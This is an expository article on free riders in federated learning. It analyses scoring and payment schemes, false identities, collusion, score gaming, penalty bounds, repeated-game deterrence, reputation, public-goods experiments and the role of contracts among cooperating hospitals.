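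The researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits for 20 rounds, choosing 10 of 30 clients in each round. Five of the 30 clients (16.7 per cent) were free riders that sent zeros, noise or old updates. Over three runs, they received an average of 10.3 per cent of the tokens under graded scores but 24.5 per cent under the private version's pass-or-fail test. The private version also roughly doubled the inequality of payments among honest clients. Every run had at least one round in which nobody passed, so the contract couldn't pay anyone.

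The score itself was part of the problem because the average includes each client's own update, so every update resembles it to some extent. As the model improved, the honest updates shrank but the noise didn't, so noise made up more of the average. In one run, the honest clients' mean score fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five, while the score for noise rose from 6 to 49. In the last four rounds, only free riders passed the test, and they received all the tokens. The graded scores were also misleading in the late rounds, but they had given free riders so few tokens earlier that the free riders' share of all tokens stayed below their share of the clients. Leaving each client's own update out of the average would remove this bias.

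Even with better scores, a pass-or-fail payment gives clients no reason to do more than reach the threshold. Suppose a hospital would score 90 by labelling 10,000 scans and 55 by labelling 2,000. If both scores pass, it gets the same payment either way and has no reason to label the other 8,000. Paying it in proportion to its score would restore the incentive, but anyone who saw the payment could work out the score. Paying by contribution generally conflicts with privacy, because the more closely a payment follows a client's contribution, the more it reveals about that contribution.

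The experiment provided modest privacy because it hid scores from the public but let the server see every update. Secure aggregation would hide the updates from the server, but then the server couldn't calculate these scores. Sendros and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof isn't yet tied to the score the server calculated, so in principle a client could prove a score of its own choosing. The server would need to sign each score to prevent this.

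### False identities

Payment by score also gives a free rider a reason to join several times. Suppose n honest clients have an average score of H, and one free rider controls K identities that each score L. If all of them pass and commit equal resources, the free rider's share of the tokens is

- **Graded scores:** K·L / (n·H + K·L)
- **Pass or fail:** K / (n + K)

With 20 honest clients scoring 75 and one false identity scoring 50, the free rider's share is 3.2 per cent under graded scores and 4.8 per cent under the pass-or-fail test. With ten false identities, the shares rise to 25 and 33 per cent. Sendros and colleagues prove that the private, pass-or-fail version always gives the free rider more when honest clients score higher on average than the false identities. Graded scores make false identities less profitable, but each one still increases the free rider's share.

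Payments for influence resist this better. If a hospital supplies 100 of the 1,000 records, removing them would lower the model's accuracy by 0.0034. If the hospital splits those records among ten identities and the server tests the model without each identity in turn, the ten drops in accuracy add up to 0.0032, so the hospital earns slightly less by splitting. An identity that submits only copies adds almost nothing.

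### Collusion

Pang and colleagues argue that choosing the peer at random makes it hard for clients to coordinate. That works against small groups. If three of ten hospitals agree to send matching updates, each has a two in nine chance of being compared with another member of the group. If nine of them agree, the chance is eight in nine, and the honest hospital looks wrong. A single free rider with enough false identities can form such a majority by itself.

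Cooperation between clients can also be useful, and *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* proposes a measure called the price of cooperation to distinguish useful cooperation from harmful cooperation. It is the change in welfare when a group starts to cooperate, divided by the size of the original welfare, where welfare is how well the federation achieves its actual goal. Despite the name, a higher value is better. The value would be positive for hospitals that agree on how to label a difficult kind of tumour, and negative for hospitals that share one set of faked updates.

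Both groups might send unusually similar updates. The paper suggests testing pairs or groups of clients for linked anomalies, but similarity alone would show only that clients are coordinating, not whether they are doing harm.

### Gaming the score

Clients can also raise their scores by working on the wrong thing. The same paper measures how far a system allows this with a manipulability index. It takes the most that a client can raise the score by changing its own behaviour, relative to any gain in welfare that the change brings. A second measure, the price of gaming, is the share of welfare lost when some clients game the score:

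(welfare without gaming − welfare with gaming) / welfare without gaming.

The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes in ten classes, with 30 clients and 40 rounds. The public score covered only five of the classes. In one version, 30 per cent of the clients ignored the other five classes in training and fitted their models to the public test examples.

| | Everyone trains normally | 30 per cent game the score |
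|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the public score | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Overall test accuracy | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on the other five classes | 89.8% | 86.2% |

With welfare defined as accuracy on the five unscored classes, the price of gaming was 4 per cent. The model would have appeared to improve if the server had checked only the first two rows. These clients did train, so a detector of faked updates would not test for this kind of gaming.

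A private test should be harder to game, but hiding the test wasn't enough to raise welfare in the paper's simulations. Cutting the weight of the public score from 100 to 20 per cent shrank the gap between the measured score and welfare from 0.058 to 0.011, but participation fell from 67 to 60 per cent and welfare fell from 0.34 to 0.31.

### Penalties that are too low or too high

The paper also derives a lower and an upper limit for penalties. Clients still gain from gaming the system if penalties are below the lower limit, and they give up useful cooperation for fear of a false accusation if penalties are above the upper one.

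As with deposits, the lower limit on the penalty is the gain from gaming divided by the increase in the chance of a penalty. If free riding gains a hospital 0.097 and raises its chance of a penalty from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty has to be at least 0.24. Suppose two hospitals each gain 0.03 by agreeing on labelling methods, but this makes their updates more alike and raises each one's chance of a penalty from 10 to 20 per cent. They will stop cooperating if the penalty is above 0.30. The server should therefore choose a penalty between 0.24 and 0.30.

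If they gained only 0.02 by cooperating, the upper limit would be 0.20, and no penalty could deter free riding without also deterring cooperation. The paper states that the lower limit never exceeds the upper one, but its proof doesn't rule out this case.

Both limits depend on detection. The paper assumes that harmful gaming is more likely to be penalized than some honest alternative. If both were equally likely to be penalized, no penalty would be high enough to deter gaming. In the simulations, raising the penalty setting fivefold reduced the price of gaming only from 0.67 to 0.64.

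To catch more gaming with a limited budget, the paper suggests choosing clients to audit one at a time. At each step, the server adds the client whose audit would reduce gaming the most, given those already chosen. If each extra audit helps less when more audits are already in place, this method achieves at least 63 per cent of the reduction that the best possible choice of clients would. The server needs some evidence about its clients beforehand to estimate how much each audit would help.

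### How accurate the measurement has to be

A server can tolerate much larger errors when it pays clients than when it expels them, because expulsion requires it to be right about each client. Under the zero-sum transfer, a hospital receives 0.0009 for each record by which it exceeds the others' average. If the server's estimate of each hospital's records is typically off by 30 in either direction, a hospital that supplied 46 might appear to have supplied 16 or 76, so the server would often be wrong about whether it had done its share. But each extra record raises the hospital's expected payment by the same 0.0009, so hospitals that don't mind risk still collect 464 records in total.

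How the estimate responds to real work matters more. If it rises by only half a record for each real one, the incentive is half as strong and the total falls to 149 records. The server can correct this by doubling the rate if it knows about the problem. But if clients can raise the estimate more easily by duplicating records than by collecting them, a higher rate would only encourage more duplication.

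Errors that always affect the same client don't average out either. If the server gave a children's hospital no credit for its 46 records because the hospital's updates looked strange, the hospital would net 0.769 instead of 0.811. That is still better than training alone, so it might stay, but it would have no reason to keep collecting records.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* offers some evidence on how much a server can learn by auditing only some clients. The researchers simulated six patterns of gaming on Fashion-MNIST and estimated the price of gaming from random samples of clients. The estimates typically varied by 0.022 when they audited a tenth of the clients, 0.011 with a quarter and 0.006 with half. The price of gaming was only 0.04 in the main test, so auditing a tenth of the clients would give a rough estimate at best.

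With a quarter of the clients audited, the estimates ranked the six patterns almost in the right order. At every level of auditing, they gave one false alarm and missed no serious case. A server could use such estimates to decide whether its payment rules need changing, but not to decide which unaudited clients to expel.

Privacy measures can make gaming both more harmful and harder to measure. Adding noise to every update raised the accuracy lost to gaming on the unscored classes from 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points at the highest noise level. The paper's index of gaming rose from about 0.05 to 0.11, but most of that increase came from the noise itself, which made the model less accurate even when nobody was gaming.

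## Do reputation, repeated dealings and contracts deter free riders?

Reputation, repeated dealings and contracts can deter free riders if the clients expect to work together again. A hospital that wants to keep its partners risks losing them if they learn that it has been free riding, even if the server imposes no fine. This is the best objection to separating detection from deterrence, because identifying a free rider may be enough to deter it. But the deterrent is still the partners' response, and they can respond only to what they can see. Real federations seem to rely mostly on this kind of pressure, backed by legal contracts, and hardly at all on the mechanisms that researchers have designed.

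### Training a new model every year

In *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021) study a game that the same clients repeat indefinitely, whereas the analysis so far has mostly assumed that clients train only one model together. Each client cares about its total payoff over time and decides in each period how much of its own data to use.

If the clients played only once, they would fall into at most three groups at equilibrium: those that use all their data, at most one that uses part of its data, and those that free ride. Among the ten hospitals, for example, if the one with the lowest costs had only 60 records, it would use them all, the hospital with the next-lowest costs would add about 40, and the other eight would add nothing.

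In the repeated game, clients can follow a cooperative strategy in which some of these free riders contribute. Zhang, Ma and Chen look for the version with the fewest free riders and the most data. The strategy relies on the threat that if any client contributes less than its share, all of them will return to the one-shot equilibrium permanently. Whether the threat works depends on δ, the weight a client gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.8, a gain in the next period counts for 80 per cent as much as the same gain now. A client might have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next period.

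The cooperative strategy cut the number of free riders in the simulations from 137 to 1 when δ was 0.8. It increased the data used in training by up to 82.3 per cent, and clients used all their data when δ was at least 0.87. The researchers also tried a method that only detects free riders, but it left many in place.

Detection is still necessary, however. Zhang, Ma and Chen assume that contributions are verifiable and that every client knows what the others contributed, which a server usually can't establish.

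Repeated dealings also do little to deter free riding if nobody reacts to it. In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), clients decide in each period whether to take part, based on how much of a burden participation has been so far. The paper's learning rule brings them close to an equilibrium of the one-period game. They get better at judging their own interests, but none is penalized for letting the others down.

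### How much the future has to matter

Suppose the ten hospitals train a new model every year, each supplying 100 new records and netting 0.787. A hospital that supplies nothing gains 0.0966 that year. With probability q, the others find out and exclude it permanently. It then trains alone from the next year on, which nets it 0.1368 a year less than membership would. A loss that starts next year and never ends is worth δ/(1 − δ) times one year's loss, so free riding doesn't pay if

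q × 0.1368 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.0966,

or, rearranged,

δ ≥ 0.0966 / (0.0966 + 0.1368q).

The table gives the smallest δ that deters free riding. The last column uses Zhang, Ma and Chen's punishment instead of exclusion, and applies to a hospital that would be one of the nine free riders after cooperation collapsed.

| Chance of getting caught | Smallest δ if the group excludes the free rider | Smallest δ if cooperation collapses |
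|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Detection deters free riding here because being caught has a consequence. A detector that catches only half of all free riders is enough to deter hospitals that value next year 0.6 times as much as this year.

Exclusion works better than a general collapse because a free rider still nets 0.75 a year after a collapse, when it benefits from the one hospital that still collects records. A collapse also punishes the nine hospitals that did nothing wrong.

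It's hard to say what δ would be in practice. A hospital that discounts next year's benefits by 5 per cent and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of another round has a δ of about 0.67. If it puts that chance at only 25 per cent, δ is at most 0.25, and even certain detection doesn't deter it from free riding.

### What weakens the threat

The calculation assumes that last year's model is useless. If an excluded hospital's copy still had an accuracy of 0.75 the next year and became useless after that, δ would have to be 0.52 instead of 0.41, even if free riding were always detected. If the copy never went out of date, exclusion would be no punishment, since the hospital could keep using a model with an accuracy of 0.883 without collecting another record.

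The calculation also assumes that the group never excludes an honest hospital. Suppose each honest member has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly excluded each year. Membership is then worth less, so δ has to be at least 0.63 instead of 0.59 when the group catches half of all free riders, and 0.98 instead of 0.88 when it catches a tenth. If the annual chance of wrongful exclusion exceeds about 59 per cent of the chance of catching a free rider, no value of δ is high enough.

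Under-contribution is harder to deter than faking because partners are less likely to notice it. A hospital that trains on 20 records instead of 100 gains 0.077. If its partners have a 5 per cent chance of noticing, δ must be at least 0.92 to deter it.

Finally, the group has to be willing to carry out the exclusion. Nine hospitals lose nothing by expelling a tenth that supplies no data. But if the tenth apologises and offers to supply 100 records every year, each of the others would gain 0.003 a year by taking it back. Hospitals that expect to be forgiven can expect no penalty for a first offence. The temptation to forgive is greater in a small federation. If there were only two hospitals, expelling one would end the project, and the honest one would lose 0.059 a year.

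### When data accumulate

Bi, Gupta and Yang (2024), in *Understanding Partnership Formation and Repeated Contributions in Federated Learning*, model two clients that keep what they learned in earlier rounds, dropping the assumption that clients start afresh each time. In every round, each client gathers new data and chooses whether to contribute it to the partnership at a cost.

Bi and colleagues find that a partnership forms only if the clients are not too forward-looking, although patience normally helps cooperation in repeated games. More data can improve a model only so much, while clients bear the cost of contributing in every round. Suppose two hospitals each gather 100 records a year and have the same accuracy curve as before. If δ is 0.5, contributing every year is better than working alone as long as it costs less than 0.024 a year. If δ is 0.9, it has to cost less than 0.0026.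 Their analysis counts each improvement only once, when it arrives, so it undervalues partnerships whose members keep using the better model for years.

The paper also compares two penalties. If the server withholds the model from a client that doesn't contribute, the client catches up as soon as it contributes again, so it suffers only a delay. If the partner responds by never contributing again, the client has still benefited from one round of the partner's data without contributing. Bi and colleagues find that the penalties are sufficient only when combined. The client then gets nothing from its partner in that round or afterwards, so it is no better off than if it had never joined.

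However, their proofs consider a client that first defects in the opening round, when it has the most to lose. If contributing costs 0.01 a year and δ is 0.5, the two hospitals do best to cooperate for two years and then stop, because in the third year the partner's next 100 records are worth only about 0.006 to each of them. Neither hospital then wants to continue the partnership, so the threat of ending it no longer deters them from defecting.

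Something like this may happen in practice. Bi and colleagues interviewed four researchers and practitioners for the paper's online appendix and concluded that most partnerships dissolve after training one model. Participants quite often drop out before then. A hospital that expects this has little future cooperation to lose by free riding.

### Reputation as part of the payoff

A client might still behave well if free riding on one partner would damage its standing with others. In *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2026) simulated this for a network with no server. Clients sit on a grid and exchange models with their four neighbours. A cooperating client shares the model it has trained, while a free rider sends back the parameters it received.

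The clients don't calculate their best choice. After each round, a client picks a neighbour at random and may copy its behaviour, with probability

1 / (1 + e^((own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K)),

where K measures how erratic the clients are. With K at 1, a client whose neighbour earned 2 more than it did has an 88 per cent chance of copying that neighbour. Without reputation, free riding spread until fewer than 5 per cent of clients cooperated. When cooperating raised a client's reputation and free riding lowered it, cooperation approached 100 per cent and average accuracy rose from about 70 to 82 per cent.

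But reputation works in this simulation because Huynh and colleagues add it to the payoffs, as a reward for cooperating and what is in effect a fine for free riding. The simulation can't show whether, or how much, a real client would mind a bad reputation.

### Naming and punishing in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people contribute more when others can see what they do. In *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, Andreoni and Petrie (2004) put students in groups of five and gave each of them 20 tokens per round. A student received 2 cents for each token they kept. If they contributed a token, each of the five members received 1 cent, so contributing cost the student 1 cent and produced 5 cents for the group. Students played eight rounds with the same group before joining another. The four main versions of the experiment, with 140 students in all, differed in what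 group members could see.

| What members saw, besides the group's total | Share of tokens contributed | How often students contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Each member's contribution | 26.9% | 46.3% |
| Each member's photo | 39.5% | 22.4% |
| Both, so they knew who had contributed what | 48.1% | 21.9% |

Showing the amounts or the photos alone made no statistically significant difference to average contributions, but showing both raised them by 59 per cent. Linking people to their contributions therefore had some effect even without a penalty. However, students still kept more than half their tokens, and by the eighth round with a group they were contributing only 27 per cent.

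In another version, members learned only whether each person had contributed 0–14 tokens or 15–20. Nearly a third of contributions were then exactly 15 tokens, compared with 12 per cent when members saw exact amounts. A federation that published only whether each hospital had met a threshold might find many hospitals contributing just enough to meet it.

Fehr and Gächter (1999) added punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Their 112 students played in groups of four, again with 20 tokens each per round, and every contributed token paid 0.4 of a token to each member. In half the rounds, students saw what each anonymous member had contributed and could then pay to reduce that member's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10 per cent of the other student's earnings for the round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away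 all of that student's earnings for the round.

Purely selfish students would never have paid to punish anyone, but many students did. In groups that stayed together, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, enough to lose about two thirds of their earnings. The threat had a large effect on contributions:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
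|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round only | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which students saw individual contributions but couldn't punish anyone. These students contributed no more than those who saw only how the group had done. Andreoni and Petrie found the same when they revealed amounts without photos. Both experiments suggest that revealing contributions does little unless it has a consequence, such as embarrassment or a loss of money.

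Hospitals in a cross-silo project know who their partners are, so they are more like the students who saw photos. Publishing each hospital's contribution might raise contributions somewhat without a penalty. But the students knew the exact contributions. If a server has to estimate them from updates, publishing the estimates would shame hospitals on much weaker evidence.

Organisations may also respond differently from people. A manager who cuts the labelling budget might never meet the partners this harms. Punishment could be less reliable too, because Fehr and Gächter attribute much of it to anger. A hospital's board would want a better reason than that to pay for legal action. But a hospital's reputation can be worth far more than the $26 to $34 that the average student earned. We can't tell from either experiment which of these differences matters most.

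### What contracts add

Kuo and colleagues heard about legal contracts in all 21 interviews. These contracts cover the training procedure, the data each client should provide, who may use the model and how, and the penalties for violations. Because they set out consequences in advance, they are mechanisms in the economic sense.

Every deployment also had one trusted coordinator, usually the client that led the consortium, to draw up contracts, combine the updates and monitor the system. Contracts give clients a legal way to retaliate and enough trust to go ahead, though Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract is no technical defence against an attack.

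A contractual penalty can be smaller if the hospitals also expect to work together again. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the group catches half of all free riders. Exclusion alone would deter free riding only if δ were at least 0.59, so the group must add a penalty of about 0.06. Without exclusion, the penalty would have to be 0.19.

Under a contract, though, a free rider is caught only if someone can prove a violation. A deposit can be forfeited automatically after a failed check, but a hospital can dispute a contractual penalty in court, where a detector that flags nearly one honest client per round wouldn't be persuasive evidence. Contracts handle under-contribution better than detectors do, because a contract can require a hospital to label 10,000 scans and allow an auditor to visit and count them.

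The four people Bi and colleagues interviewed gave a less reassuring account. They saw no systematic way to enforce contributions beyond participants' goodwill, and said some participants contribute only part of their information. Both accounts could be accurate, since a contract may include a penalty that is unenforceable because nobody can show what a client held back. Kuo and colleagues don't report any case in which a federation enforced such a penalty.

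### Choosing partners instead of policing them

The federations in the interviews avoid much of the problem by choosing their members. They tend to form among organisations of similar size, require roughly equal contributions and give everyone the final model. Kuo and colleagues call this solution simple but restrictive.

A minimum contribution rule may be enough for similar clients, since requiring at least 47 records from each of the ten hospitals brings them to the best total for the group. Someone must still count the records, and the rule excludes a clinic that has only 20.

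Bi and colleagues also heard that strangers are generally unwilling to join a partnership. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described an inner circle of more experienced organisations that lead a network, and an outer circle that is happy just to take part. Another interviewee suggested that two small competitors might work together against a larger one. Members of a lasting network also avoid negotiating new standards for every project, which gives them another reason not to risk expulsion.

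*Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) presents an algorithm for choosing partners. It divides clients into separate groups, taking into account that some of them compete, and lets a client benefit from others only if at least one other client can benefit from it. This rule excludes clients with nothing to offer, including a clinic willing to share data that are no use to anyone else. It doesn't ensure that a hospital with useful data will keep supplying them after it joins.

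Kuo and colleagues found that clients and platforms don't actively consider the algorithms researchers have proposed for estimating contributions and setting incentives. Contributions were estimated in only one real project, by a group of academics using a system separate from the clients' network. Clients negotiate case by case because their concerns seldom fit the existing frameworks. One platform developer suggested starting with the benefit to all members and only then asking whether it needs balancing "in such a granular fashion".

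The interviews are too limited to show that such algorithms are useless. Only four of the 21 interviewees worked for client organisations, while ten worked for platforms and seven were researchers. Ten interviewees were still working on proofs of concept. The interviews also cover collaborations that got started, so they don't show how many never did because the organisations didn't trust one another, or how many members are free riding unnoticed.

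The interviews suggest that a coordinator with a signed contract needs to show that a known partner supplied less data than it promised, with evidence strong enough to justify a penalty. Detection research usually addresses a different task, spotting a stranger's fake update. Incentive mechanisms are most useful where there are no contracts or long-standing relationships, for example among hospitals that have never worked together, or when a clinic with 500 scans wants to join a group of large hospitals.
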